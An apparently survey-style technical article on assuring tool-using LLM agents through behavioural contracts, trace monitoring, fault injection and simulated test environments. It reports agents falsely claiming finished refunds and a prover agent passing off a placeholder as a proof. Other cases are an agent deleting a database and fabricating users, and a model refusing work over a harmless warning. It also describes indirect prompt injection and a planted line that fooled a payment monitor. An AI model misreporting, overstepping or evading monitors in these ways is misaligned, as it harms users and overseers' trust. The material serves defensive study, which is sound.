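# Layered assurance for tool-using LLM agents: contracts, stress tests, fault injection and runtime mediation

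## How tool-using agents fail, and what assurance means

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and seeing the result until the task ends. Companies use these agents to answer customers, write software and manage records, so the agents' actions change real systems. Layered assurance means using several kinds of tests and runtime controls on one agent, so that one catches what another misses. Most of the controls come from ordinary software engineering. Developers write down the behaviour they expect, run the agent in simulated environments, disturb its inputs, break its tools on purpose, and add a checkpoint that reviews the model's proposed actions before they reach real systems.

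### The agent loop

Suppose an online shop uses a helpdesk agent that reads customer emails, looks up orders, issues refunds, writes notes to memory and sends replies. The shop has three rules for refunds: they go only to the customer who placed the order, they never exceed the order's value, and a person must approve any refund above $200.

Suppose a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken. The software around the model, called the harness, puts the email, the shop's rules and a list of tools into the model's context (the text the model reads before each output). The model outputs a request to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the context. The model then requests a refund, a note and a reply, one after another, and stops.

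Each of these requests is a tool call, a short structured text containing the name of a function and its arguments, such as an order number and an amount. The model produces the text, and other software turns it into a payment. The payment, the saved note and the sent reply are side effects, meaning changes outside the agent. The trace is the ordered record of the run, including its messages, calls, results, and memory reads and writes.

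Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard whose main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month by July 2026, according to its release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The MCP *Architecture overview* describes a server as a program that offers tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The agent's application, called the host, fetches the list of tools and calls one by name. A schema catches a refund request with a word where the amount should be, but not one for $600 instead of $60, since both are numbers. The MCP documentation leaves security policy and user consent to the host, so the developer still has to enforce the shop's refund rules.

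Retrieval means searching a store of documents and adding the best matches to the context. Agent memory works in much the same way, except that the stored text comes from the agent's own earlier steps or sessions, so a note from last month can affect a refund today. In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) say that agents differ from chatbots mainly because their plans, tool calls, retrieved evidence and memory updates can all affect the outside world, and a minor early error can grow into a high-impact action.

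### Why a good answer can hide a bad run

A reader can grade a chatbot by its answer because the answer is all it produces. The helpdesk agent's reply is only one of several side effects, and a polite, fluent reply can still be wrong about the others.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents report work that never happened, which Advani calls false success. In one case, the agent confirmed a $686 refund that the database had no record of. The study used 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an airline, retail or telecom agent for help and a program compares the final state with the correct one. The final state was wrong in 1,730 runs. Advani classified these by the wording of the agent's last message, using text patterns that agreed with human readers on 91.5% of a 200-run sample. False success made up 45%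 of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, but only 3% of the telecom failures. The telecom share may be lower because the simulated user there can check the state independently, though Advani wants evidence from more environments of that kind before calling this the cause. In total, 616 of the 9,876 runs, or about 6%, were false successes.

An agent can also break the rules and still leave the database in the correct state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas call this corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026). They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They counted a run as a success only if it passed the benchmark and the agent met six further conditions, including following policy, reporting data accurately and answering the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that passed the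 benchmark failed at least one of these conditions, with GPT-5 at the low end and Mistral-Large-3 at the high end.

GPT-5 judged the runs behind those percentages, including its own, although the researchers checked all 131 corrupt airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94 to 95% of them. Actions against policy made up only 24 to 35% of the airline violations, depending on the model, and many of the others were misstatements to the customer. The study is therefore strong evidence that outcome scores overrate agents, but weaker evidence about how often a passing run includes a forbidden side effect.

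Neither error is visible in the reply. One issue report in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) concerns an agent that described using tools the user had never enabled. The harness had no record of such calls, and a user could discover this only by comparing the agent's account with the configuration and the tool-call log.

### Five kinds of failure

*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) sorts agent failures into five classes and defines each as a condition on the trace, so that a program can check for it. The framework is aimed at systems of several cooperating agents, but its motivating scenario is also a helpdesk, and the classes apply to a single agent too.

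**Stalls and endless loops.** Suppose the order system returns a date that the harness cannot parse, and the model keeps requesting the lookup and getting the same error. To detect such stalls, Paduraru and colleagues count the remaining work (for example unresolved subtasks, pending approvals and active retries) and flag a run if the count never drops from one step to the next within a set window. They offer this only as a sufficient condition for lack of progress, so it can miss some loops. For example, an agent that keeps closing and reopening the same ticket lowers the count once per cycle and can loop forever without being flagged. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) documents 68 confirmed cases of endless loops in 47 agent projects, and in every case the repeated path lacked a strong bound.

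**Unsupported claims passed along.** The tracking service returns an empty result, and the agent saves the note "parcel lost". A week later another session retrieves the note and refunds a parcel that arrived on time. Paduraru and colleagues split a response into $J$ separate claims and compute two rates:

$$H_{\text{rate}} = \frac{\text{unsupported claims}}{J}, \qquad H_{\text{prop}} = \frac{\text{unsupported claims that later steps use}}{J}$$

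A claim counts as supported if evidence in the trace, such as a tool result or a database row, justifies it. If an agent makes ten claims, two of them unsupported, and one of those two feeds a later action, the rate of unsupported claims is 0.2 and the rate of unsupported claims that feed later actions is 0.1. The second rate matters more for the shop because it counts the errors that lead to refunds and replies. An unsupported claim can also cause harm directly. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of Air Canada, whose assistant invented a refund policy; a tribunal held the airline responsible.

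**Actions outside the agent's role.** An agent's role is the set of actions it may take and the obligations it must meet. If the helpdesk agent pays out $500 without asking for approval, it has left its role. Paduraru and colleagues expect such drift to become more likely as the context fills up. Their drift score is the share of an agent's steps that fall outside its allowed actions. One forbidden refund in 200 steps gives a score of 0.005, which looks harmless even if the refund was large, so severity needs to be measured as well. Ng and colleagues' collection includes a far worse case, in which the Replit coding agent deleted a database during a code freeze and then created 4,000 fake users.

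**Injected instructions.** The model reads the shop's rules and the customer's email in the same context, and nothing guarantees that it will treat the email only as information. An email might contain a line telling the assistant to forward someone's order history, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. If the agent copies that line into a note, the instruction can take effect in a later session, after the email has left the context. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a crafted email expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

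**Harmful requests carried out.** Someone openly asks for a former partner's delivery address, and the agent looks it up and sends it. The run fails because it reaches a harmful result with no refusal, containment or escalation. At a helpdesk, this failure is hard to distinguish from injection because a customer's email is both the request and untrusted text.

The first three classes follow an earlier empirical study of breakdowns in multi-agent systems, while injection and misuse come from security guidance and benchmarks. The classes overlap a good deal. For example, an injected instruction often leads to an action outside the agent's role, so the run counts under both classes. Paduraru and colleagues treat timeouts and stale data as conditions that expose these failures rather than as separate classes.

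### Testing, monitoring and mediation

Testing means running the agent under conditions the developers choose, usually before release, and recording what it does. Monitoring means checking the traces of real runs, as they happen or afterwards. Mediation means checking each proposed action before it runs and allowing, rewriting, blocking or escalating it. For the unapproved $500 refund, a test can reveal that the agent is prone to issuing such refunds, a monitor can report the refund once the call is in the trace, and a mediator can stop the payment.

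Assurance gives reasons to believe that a stated property holds under stated conditions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) divides it into claims, evidence, and an argument explaining why evidence from particular conditions supports a claim about the system in use. Developers easily neglect the argument. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) likewise treats assurance as more than a collection of tests.

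Suppose the developers test the claim that the helpdesk agent never refunds more than an order's value by running it on 500 simulated emails, and they see no excess refund. By a standard rule of thumb, zero failures in $n$ independent runs puts the true failure rate below roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence, which is 0.6% here. At 10,000 emails a month, that could still mean up to 60 excess refunds. The bound also applies to real emails only if the simulated ones resemble them, which the test results alone cannot establish.

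Monitoring observes real traffic, so it does not depend on tests resembling real use, but it covers only what the trace records and may detect a bad refund after the money has been sent. A mediator that checks each refund against the order's value gives a stronger reason to believe that refunds never exceed that value, because the check does not depend on how the model behaves. This argument still requires that every refund pass through the mediator, that the order value it reads be correct, and that it add up earlier refunds on the same order.

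Adding these reasons together is sometimes a mistake. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) notes, following older work on safety cases, that diverse evidence need not be independent. If the test's pass/fail check and the mediator both use the same wrong price list, they will give the same wrong result.

Ng and colleagues argue that agent safety should rest on runtime controls rather than on the model's training. They collected 52 public incidents from March 2016 to January 2026 and judged, in hindsight, that a working control outside the model could have fully prevented 40 of them. Their analysis identifies where controls could have been used, but doesn't measure how often such controls succeed. They also want the harness to reject a report of finished work unless the trace contains evidence that a program can check. In the helpdesk, the harness could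 guard against false success by requiring a matching entry in the payment system before the agent may close the ticket.

### A framework in four layers

The framework of Paduraru and colleagues combines these activities. It is based on contract-checked traces. The harness records every run as a trace, and a program checks the trace against behavioural contracts, which are conditions on a single step or the whole trace. Stress testing searches for small, plausible changes to the agent's inputs and surroundings that make it break a contract. Fault injection causes timeouts, corrupted data and similar faults at the tool, retrieval and memory interfaces, to see whether the system detects and handles them. The mediator governs external actions at runtime. Because it is part of the deployed system, the stress tests and injected faults test it along with the agent.

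The layers share the same contracts, which determine whether a stress test has found a failure and whether the system has contained a fault, and the mediator uses them too. A failure found in one layer can therefore become a repeatable test for the next release. But if nobody wrote a contract against sending one customer's address to another, every layer may miss that failure.

The framework draws on two older practices, runtime verification and chaos engineering. Runtime verification, as *TriCEGAR* (2026) describes it, checks whether a system's executions satisfy given properties and reacts while the system is running, which suits systems too unpredictable for conventional deterministic verification. Chaos engineering deliberately causes controlled failures in a system to test whether it can withstand them.

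Paduraru and colleagues released the framework in March 2026 and published it in the May proceedings of ENASE, a software engineering conference. The paper specifies a method but reports no experiments; an empirical study was still under way. That study is meant to compare an agent without mediation against versions with a mediator, with added limits on each agent's permissions, and with riskier actions routed to stricter checks, under normal conditions, injected faults and adversarial perturbations. Without those results, evidence that the layers work has to come from other studies, which use different agents, tasks and definitions of failure.

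## Writing expected behaviour as contracts and checking it on traces

A program can check an agent's behaviour only if the developers record what the agent did and state what it should have done. Paduraru and colleagues record each run as a Message-Action Trace, with one record per step. For the helpdesk agent's $60 kettle refund, the record would look like this:

| Field | Value for the refund step |
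|---|---|
| Step number | 3 |
| Acting agent and its role | Helpdesk agent, customer support |
| Filtered state | Ticket and order numbers, open tasks |
| Action | Refund $60 on the order |
| Result | Paid, with a payment number |
| Provenance | Links from the amount to the order lookup and the refund check |
| Step contracts checked | Allowed tool, allowed amount |
| Verdict | Pass; no violated contracts, so no severity or response to record |

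The state field holds identifiers, hashes and redacted parameters instead of whole prompts, which keeps sensitive text out of the trace. Each provenance link records how two items in the trace are related, for example that a tool result supports a claim. An ordinary log would show that the agent refunded $60, but often not where that figure came from. If a contract fails, the verdict also includes the contract's identifier, the severity, and the response, such as a retry or a block.

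### Step contracts and trace contracts

Step contracts apply to a single record, and trace contracts to the whole trace or the part recorded so far. The type of action determines which step contracts apply: a tool call triggers policy checks, for instance, and a final reply triggers checks for unsupported claims and personal data. The harness checks trace contracts as the run proceeds and again when it ends. Writing $I_k(\tau)=0$ when trace $\tau$ violates trace contract $k$, the rule for failure is:

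$$\text{Fail}(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{if } I_k(\tau) = 0 \text{ for at least one } k, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A run fails if it violates any trace contract. Violating a step contract does not by itself fail the run, so a developer who wants a single unauthorised call to fail the run needs a trace contract requiring every hard step contract to hold. A run can also satisfy every contract and still fail its task, for example by not issuing a customer's refund, so Paduraru and colleagues report task failure separately.

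They offer three contract templates, which the shop could fill in as follows:

- **Verify before acting:** every refund must follow a successful refund check within the previous two steps.
- **Least privilege:** the agent may call only the tools on its list, with refunds of at most $200 and replies only to the customer on the ticket.
- **Progress:** the number of open tasks must fall at least once in any three consecutive steps, unless the run ends.

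Suppose the agent starts with two open tasks, a refund and a reply, and produces this trace:

| Step | Action | Result | Open tasks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the order | Kettle, $60 | 2 |
| 2 | Check a $60 refund against the order | Allowed | 2 |
| 3 | Refund $60 | Paid | 1 |
| 4 | Look up the return label | Empty | 1 |
| 5 | Look up the return label | Empty | 1 |
| 6 | Look up the return label | Empty | 1 |
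| 7 | Refund $20 for the delay | Paid | 1 |
| 8 | Reply to the customer | Sent | 0 |

Least privilege holds throughout, since every tool is on the list and both refunds are under $200. Verify before acting holds at step 3, because step 2 was a check, but fails at step 7, because neither step 5 nor step 6 was. Progress fails at step 6, because the number of open tasks did not fall in steps 4 to 6. The run fails, with step 6 as the first violating step. The costlier error came at step 7, by which point the shop had paid $80 on a $60 order. The first violation shows the developer where to start reading, but it may not be the worst step.

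The example also shows a weakness in the first contract. If the agent had paid the extra $20 at step 4, the check at step 2 would have been recent enough for the contract to pass, even though that check was for a different refund. A better version would require the check to specify the same order and amount as the refund.

Some rules concern what must happen later, such as sending a confirmation email after every refund. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) expresses such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. After a refund, the checker treats the confirmation as pending until it is sent, and reports a failure only if the session ends first. The contracts also separate assumptions about the environment from guarantees by the agent. If a contract assumes that the policy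 service supplies valid refund limits and the service does not, the checker's report attributes the failure to the environment. The same checker can examine recorded traces or proposed calls before they run.

Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 recorded traces from tau2-bench against 37 rules taken from its policy documents. Claude 3.7 reached the correct final state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. When the attempts also had to follow every rule, that figure fell to 0%. Between 97% and 99% of Claude 3.7's passing traces broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. When any violation fails a run, one minor rule can determine the score, so developers need to see the violations for each contract as well as the total.

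### Storing enough to replay a failure

Paduraru and colleagues store the random seed, the tool results, the retrieved documents and the schedule of any injected faults so that they can reproduce a failed run. The seed fixes the random numbers used to choose each token (a word or piece of a word) from the model's probabilities, but it does not fix the probabilities.

Those can vary because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes with demand. A different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can slightly change the sum because computers round as they add. If two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the run may diverge, including its tool calls.

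*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 responses to one prompt at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token. The responses included 80 different texts, which were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. With calculation routines whose results do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 responses were the same. *BlockLock* (2026) instead gets identical outputs by fixing the batch size and the shape of the calculation for each deployment. Both methods require control of the server, which customers of a hosted model rarely have. Providers may also put a new model behind an old name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, so the replay record should include the model version.

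*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats the model's output as another unpredictable input and records it. The harness can then reproduce a failure exactly by playing back the recorded outputs and tool results. This is enough to test a corrected contract or a repaired harness. To find out whether a new prompt prevents the failure, the developer has to call the model again, preferably many times. The stored tool results can then be used only until the agent makes a call that was not in the original run.

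### Agent Behavioral Contracts

The shop cannot accept even one refund to the wrong person, but it can tolerate a curt sentence if the agent soon returns to a polite tone. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore distinguishes hard conditions, which the agent must never violate, from soft ones, which it may violate briefly. Both kinds can apply to the agent's state or its actions. A contract also contains preconditions for starting and recovery steps. Developers write it in ContractSpec, a structured text format, and the Python library AgentAssert checks it at every turn. By default, AgentAssert only reports a soft violation, and the developer has to supply the correction, such as a prompt asking the model to rewrite its reply.

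Because a model's output varies, Bhardwaj defines compliance by probability. An agent satisfies a contract with parameters $(p, \delta, k)$ over a session if two conditions hold:

1. With probability at least $p$, every hard constraint holds at every step.
2. With probability at least $p$, whenever the share of satisfied soft constraints falls below $1-\delta$, it returns to at least $1-\delta$ within $k$ steps.

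With $p = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.1$, $k = 3$ and ten soft constraints, at least 95% of sessions must be free of hard violations. In at least 95% of sessions, the agent must get back to at most one soft-constraint failure within three steps whenever two or more fail at once. Comparing published figures takes some care because *AgentAssay* (2026) restates the definition with $k$ as the number of consecutive observations.

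The paper uses a calculation to show the value of recovery. If an agent complies with probability 0.99 at each step, independently, it complies throughout 100 steps with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the probability that no violation goes unrepaired is at least $1 - 100 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.95$. Bhardwaj describes this as turning exponential decay into linear decay, but under the same assumptions the exact probability is $0.9995^{100} \approx 0.951$, and it still decays exponentially with the number of steps, only more slowly. The second calculation also counts a run as successful if the agent violates the contract and later repairs the violation. This is reasonable for violations of tone, but a later correction may not recover money sent to a stranger.

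**The drift bound.** The paper also scores how far an agent has drifted from its contract, from 0 to 1. The score $D$ is a weighted average of the share of constraints violated and the distance between the agent's recent mix of actions and a reference mix. The paper assumes that $D$ changes over time as

$$dD = (\alpha - \gamma D)\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate at which the agent drifts by itself, $\gamma$ is the strength of the contract's correction, and $\sigma\,dW$ is random noise. Correction grows with drift, so the two forces balance on average at

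$$D^* = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.2$ per turn, the long-run average score is $\alpha/\gamma = 0.1$. Doubling the correction $\gamma$ to 0.4 halves the average to 0.05. Individual sessions can exceed this "bound" because it is an average. With $\sigma = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\gamma} \approx 0.03$, so scores of 0.13 would be common.

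Bhardwaj and a follow-up, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), emphasize the condition $\gamma > \alpha$, which keeps average drift below 1. The drift score cannot exceed 1 by definition, so this condition guarantees almost nothing. A developer needs a much lower drift target, and measured values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to reach it.

**Composing contracts.** Suppose the shop splits its helpdesk into an intake agent and a payments agent. Bhardwaj gives four conditions under which their separate contracts combine into one contract for the pair. The intake agent's output must have the type the payments agent expects. It must also meet the payments agent's preconditions, for example by including a verified order number. The payments agent's contract must not forbid any action that the intake agent's contract allows. Finally, if the intake agent recovers from an error, its output must still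 meet the payments agent's preconditions.

The third condition would require the payments agent to have every permission the intake agent has, such as reading the inbox. This conflicts with giving each agent only the permissions it needs.

Reliability also falls as a chain of agents gets longer. If five agents each comply with probability 0.95, and four handovers each succeed with probability 0.98, the whole chain complies with probability $0.95^5 \times 0.98^4 \approx 0.71$. This multiplication assumes that one agent's failure does not make another's more likely, which is doubtful if all five use the same model. Adding up the failure probabilities gives a lower bound without that assumption, $1 - 5 \times 0.05 - 4 \times 0.02 = 0.67$. In this example, dependence between failures can therefore lower the chain's reliability by at most about 0.04, and most of the loss comes from the chain's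 length.

### What the contract experiments found

Bhardwaj's main experiment compared seven models with and without a contract in 420 six-turn conversations about personal finance. GPT-4o-mini judged every turn against twelve constraints. Average compliance with the hard constraints was 97.3% with the contract and 96.1% without, and only Mistral Large 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 improved significantly. Only the agents with contracts had the rules in their prompts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of enforcing the rules from the effect of telling the model what they are.

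Agents with contracts committed 5.2 to 6.8 soft-constraint violations per session, against 0 to 0.3 for agents without them. Bhardwaj calls this a transparency effect, in which contracts reveal violations that would otherwise stay hidden. But the same evaluator, run afterwards on the sessions without contracts, found almost no violations. On these data, the agents with contracts either behaved worse on the soft constraints or were measured differently, and the study does not establish which.

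AgentAssert also detected every violation in 200 synthetic scenarios. This result confirms that the program applies its own rules correctly, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, but it does not measure the detection rate for live agents.

*OPAL* (2026) offers better evidence that enforcement can matter. Its coding agents rewrite mathematical proofs so that a computer needs less computation to check them. In one rejected attempt, an agent had replaced a proof with a placeholder, which made checking very fast but proved nothing. Without the contract, the system accepted 27 of 30 results, and the full contract later rejected 13 of these as fabricated. With the contract in force, it accepted 26 of 30. None of these 26 counts as fabricated, because the contract also defines fabrication. The more informative comparison is the number of genuine results, which was 26 with the contract and 14 without it. Proofs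 suit contracts unusually well, because a program can decide whether a proof is valid.

### Does the drift model fit real agents?

Bhardwaj tested the drift equation in 12-turn sessions with four models. The fitted curves explained between 49% and 75% of the variation, which Bhardwaj treats as confirmation, but the shape of the data suggests otherwise. Under the equation, average drift moves towards $D^*$ fastest at the beginning and then levels off. GPT-5.2's drift instead stayed near 0.083 for the first eight turns and climbed to 0.169 by the twelfth. The other three models also drifted more in the second half, and the sessions ended too soon to show whether drift would level off.

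AgentAssert also computed no drift score for agents without a contract, so the experiment had no baseline for how fast these agents drift on their own, which is what $\alpha$ is supposed to represent.

A further experiment tests this more directly by removing parts of the contract in turn. Removing recovery should weaken $\gamma$ and raise average drift. Yet GPT-5.2's average drift was 0.084 with the full contract, without recovery and with no constraints. Each of the other three models also had the same average, to three decimal places, across all five versions of the contract. Bhardwaj concludes that drift monitoring works independently of the constraints, but this is hard to reconcile with a drift score that includes the share of constraints violated. The results also give no sign that recovery reduces drift, so developers have no good reason yet to rely on $\alpha/\gamma$ as a safety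 margin.

### Monitoring recorded attacks with temporal logic

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested contracts on thousands of existing traces without running an agent. They wrote the contracts in metric first-order temporal logic, which can express the order of events, the time between them, and conditions on data such as "for every payee", and checked them with an existing monitoring program, MonPoly. Most of the traces came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of indirect prompt injection in settings such as banking and email, and from STAC, a set of 483 attacks that chain individually harmless calls.

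The study divides policies into four classes by the information needed to decide them. An action-local policy needs only the current call, such as a $200 limit on refunds. A relational policy needs data from earlier in the trace, such as a rule that refunds can go only to customers who appeared in the order system's results. A metric policy depends on elapsed time, such as a rule that approvals expire after 24 hours. A content-semantic policy, such as a ban on promising compensation that the shop doesn't offer, depends on what a text means, and this kind of monitor can't decide it.

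Kekatos and colleagues began with five generic obligations. Each requires prior approval for one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. At least one obligation fired on 71.8% of the STAC attacks and on 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks against GPT-4o. In 52.4% of those successful AgentDojo attacks, the warning came before the final harmful call.

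The obligations also fired on 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). In banking, where the agent's job is to pay people, they fired on 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider this acceptable for choosing runs that a person should review, but too high for blocking actions.

Much of the problem comes from the traces. AgentDojo gives the agent one user message and then lets it work alone, so none of its runs contains an approval. A rule that requires earlier approval therefore fires on every risky action, and an obligation meant to depend on history depends only on the current action. In τ-bench, where the policy requires agents to ask before changing anything, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contained the user's permission before a change. The same obligations could be far more selective there, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so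 it can't be used to measure detection.

Relational policies did better. When the rule flagged only payments to people who had not appeared in earlier account data, false alarms in banking fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

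The first version of this rule accepted any text that looked like account data, which an attacker can write. A single planted line made the monitor accept the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to accept a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent had requested. This stopped the tested attack completely, without changing detection or false alarms. The two versions gave identical results on traces without such an attack, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the flaw.

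None of the attack benchmarks records timestamps, so the study could test metric policies only on logs written for the study. MonPoly gave the right verdicts on these logs, which shows that the logic can express time limits but not how often real agents break them.

### What contracts miss

A contract can use only facts that appear in the trace. Xiao and colleagues left out every tau2-bench rule that needed information from the database, so a trace can satisfy all 37 of their rules and still violate the written policy. Rules about meaning, such as requiring a tone score of at least 0.7, similarly depend on another program to produce the score, often a classifier or an LLM judge, and errors in that score can make the contract check wrong.

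How many unsafe records the rules catch depends on how developers write them. R-Judge is a collection of 571 agent records, 301 of them unsafe. The generic obligations of Kekatos and colleagues caught 23.6% of the unsafe records, while the contracts of Xiao and colleagues caught 87%. Xiao and colleagues' contracts can also match patterns in text and were derived from R-Judge's own list of risks, so some of the difference may come from fitting the rules to the benchmark.

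Contracts can also create false confidence, because a missing rule looks the same as one the agent always follows. When Bhardwaj removed the soft constraints from GPT-5.2's contract, the model's overall reliability score rose from 0.949 to 0.975 because there were fewer rules to violate. Bhardwaj warns that a developer could write a few shallow rules, see high scores and wrongly conclude that the agent behaves well.

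A rule can also exist but be wrong. Kekatos and colleagues initially recognised approvals by searching tool names for certain strings, including "ack", short for "acknowledge". Because "slack" contains "ack", the monitor mistook 595 calls that added or removed Slack workspace members for approvals. Each false approval suppressed every later obligation in its run. Fixing this and a related error with read-only tools raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. The corrected matching still misclassified seven of the 54 tool names that the team had labelled by hand to check it.

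## Simulating the tools, data and users an agent will meet

Developers must run an agent to check it against a contract, but before release they do not want those runs to move real money or email real customers. They therefore build a simulated environment with stand-in tools, data and users, where the agent can complete a whole task. The test results depend on how closely the stand-ins match the real ones. If the simulated payment system accepts a refund that the real one would refuse, an agent can pass every test and still fail in production.

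### What a test environment needs

When the helpdesk agent refunds $60 for the broken kettle, the simulated environment has to reply in the real payment system's format. The real system would also create a payment, reduce the order's refundable balance to zero, mark the order as refunded and add a line to its log. The environment has to record these changes, because the agent may look up the order again or attempt a second refund, and the reply should then be consistent with what happened before.

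The agent also needs a customer who supplies the order number when asked, changes their mind or loses patience. Time has to pass, and some events have to happen without the agent. A refund may take three days to arrive, or the courier may update the parcel's status mid-conversation. Before each run, the developers need to reset everything to the same starting point so that one run's refund does not affect the next. They also need an oracle, a procedure that decides whether the run passed, preferably by inspecting the final records instead of trusting the agent's reply.

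Simulating the tools takes most of the work. Developers can write the simulated tools by hand, have a language model write them from recorded calls to the real service, or have a language model make up each response during the test.

### Hand-written services with a database

In τ-bench, each tool is an ordinary function that reads or changes a small database. In τ²-bench, the simulated customer has tools too. ToolSandbox, another hand-written environment, also has tools whose results depend on earlier calls.

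In an environment like this, the refund function finds the order, confirms that the balance covers $60, records the payment and returns a confirmation. If the agent asks for another $60, the function checks the new balance, which is too low, and rejects the request. The same sequence of calls from the same starting data always gives the same results.

However, the function reflects what its developers believe about the real service. They might make it return the whole updated order, including the new balance, when the real payment system returns only a payment number. An agent that had no trouble in testing would look for a balance in production, find none and perhaps guess one.

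In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for such differences. ClawsBench imitates Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive with five mock services, each with its own database. They sent requests from real accounts, saved 169 request-response pairs and compared the real responses with those of the mocks. They checked which fields were present, what type each value had, what an empty list looked like and how each change affected other records. They also wrote 328 automated tests to catch further differences in structure.

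The team found 11 recurring classes of bug through the comparison and fixed them before running any experiments. In the most frequent class, which includes the refund example, the mock returned a full record after a change, while the real service returned only a few fields. Some mocks returned an empty field that the real service leaves out. Others lacked default items that every real account has, or stored a fixed value where the real service calculates one. The team also documented 65 quirks of the real services.

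These checks apply only to the parts of each service that the team mocked, such as 45 of Slack's 83 methods, and to the services as they were in March 2026. The mocks also leave out delays, rate limits and simultaneous access, so a helpdesk agent tested on them would never encounter a colleague who refunds the same order a second earlier. Li and colleagues say they cannot confirm that simpler mocks would have produced different scores. Their work is good evidence that hand-written mocks start out with many errors, but it does not show how much those errors distort test results.

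One remaining difference, a warning in the mocks that authentication was disabled, did affect the agents. In a harness called OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 stopped because of the warning in 39 runs, but it carried on normally after the same warning in another harness, Codex. GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw had the lowest rate of unsafe actions of the six models tested, 7%, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to such refusals. The warning therefore made GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw look safer than it was.

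### Simulator code written from recorded calls

Writing mocks by hand takes a lot of work for each new service. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, had a language model write most of the code instead. They set up test accounts on 12 MCP servers for applications such as Slack, Instagram and the workplace platform Lark. People wrote valid calls for each tool, and a model turned these into invalid ones, for example by removing a required field or combining contradictory arguments. The team ran the calls on the real servers and recorded the responses. A model then used these recordings and each tool's schema to write a Python program that checks the arguments, updates the stored user data and returns a response.

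Once the program exists, it handles a refund much as a hand-written mock would. Its particular weakness is behavior missing from the recordings. If nobody recorded a second refund on the same order, the model has to guess whether the real system would refuse it. A wrong guess becomes part of the code and is repeated in every later test.

Wang and colleagues tested this method on 50 recorded calls to Lark, 25 that had succeeded on the real service and 25 that had failed. Their simulator matched the real service on success or failure in 47 cases (94%). A simulator based only on the documentation matched it in 29 cases (58%). It rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls and accepted 8 of the 25 invalid ones.

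The large difference suggests that documentation alone is a poor basis for a simulator. The 94% figure is less certain, because 50 calls to a single application give a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 98%. The team also restored the correct data before every call, so the comparison is fair for single calls but cannot reveal errors that build up over a conversation, such as a balance the simulator failed to update three steps earlier.

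### Responses written by a language model

ToolEmu, released in 2023, used a language model instead of code to simulate tools. The model read a description of the tool and the agent's call, then wrote a plausible response. According to the comparison of benchmarks by Li and colleagues, ToolEmu covered 311 tools in 144 test tasks. Building that many tools by hand would have taken a lot of work.

In the simplest form of the method, the model reads the call and writes that the shop has refunded $60, without calculating the refund. If the agent then looks up the order, the model has to infer from the earlier messages that the refundable balance is now zero. It may get this wrong, change the kettle's price or make up a rule that refunds close after 14 days.

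Later systems add checks and a record of the state. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed rules with a language model. The rules check that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right types. A model then looks for errors of meaning, such as a company's name where the tool expects its stock symbol. If the call seems valid, a model writes the response and updates a short text summary of the state. After the refund, that summary might change from "refundable: $60" to "refundable: $0". Finally, an LLM judge compares the summary and the calls with the user's goal.

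In a test of these checks, Gecko caught every type or format error but only 63% to 71% of errors of meaning, depending on the model. Gecko would return a plausible response to the remaining calls, even where the real tool might reject them.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how simulated tool responses affect the final verdict. The judge assessed GPT-4o's solutions to a set of tasks twice, once with results from real tools and once with simulated results. It recognised 96.7% of the successful solutions with real results and 91.3% with simulated results, so simulation made it slightly more likely to reject a good solution. It recognised 87.5% of the failed solutions in both cases, which means it missed one in eight even with real tools.

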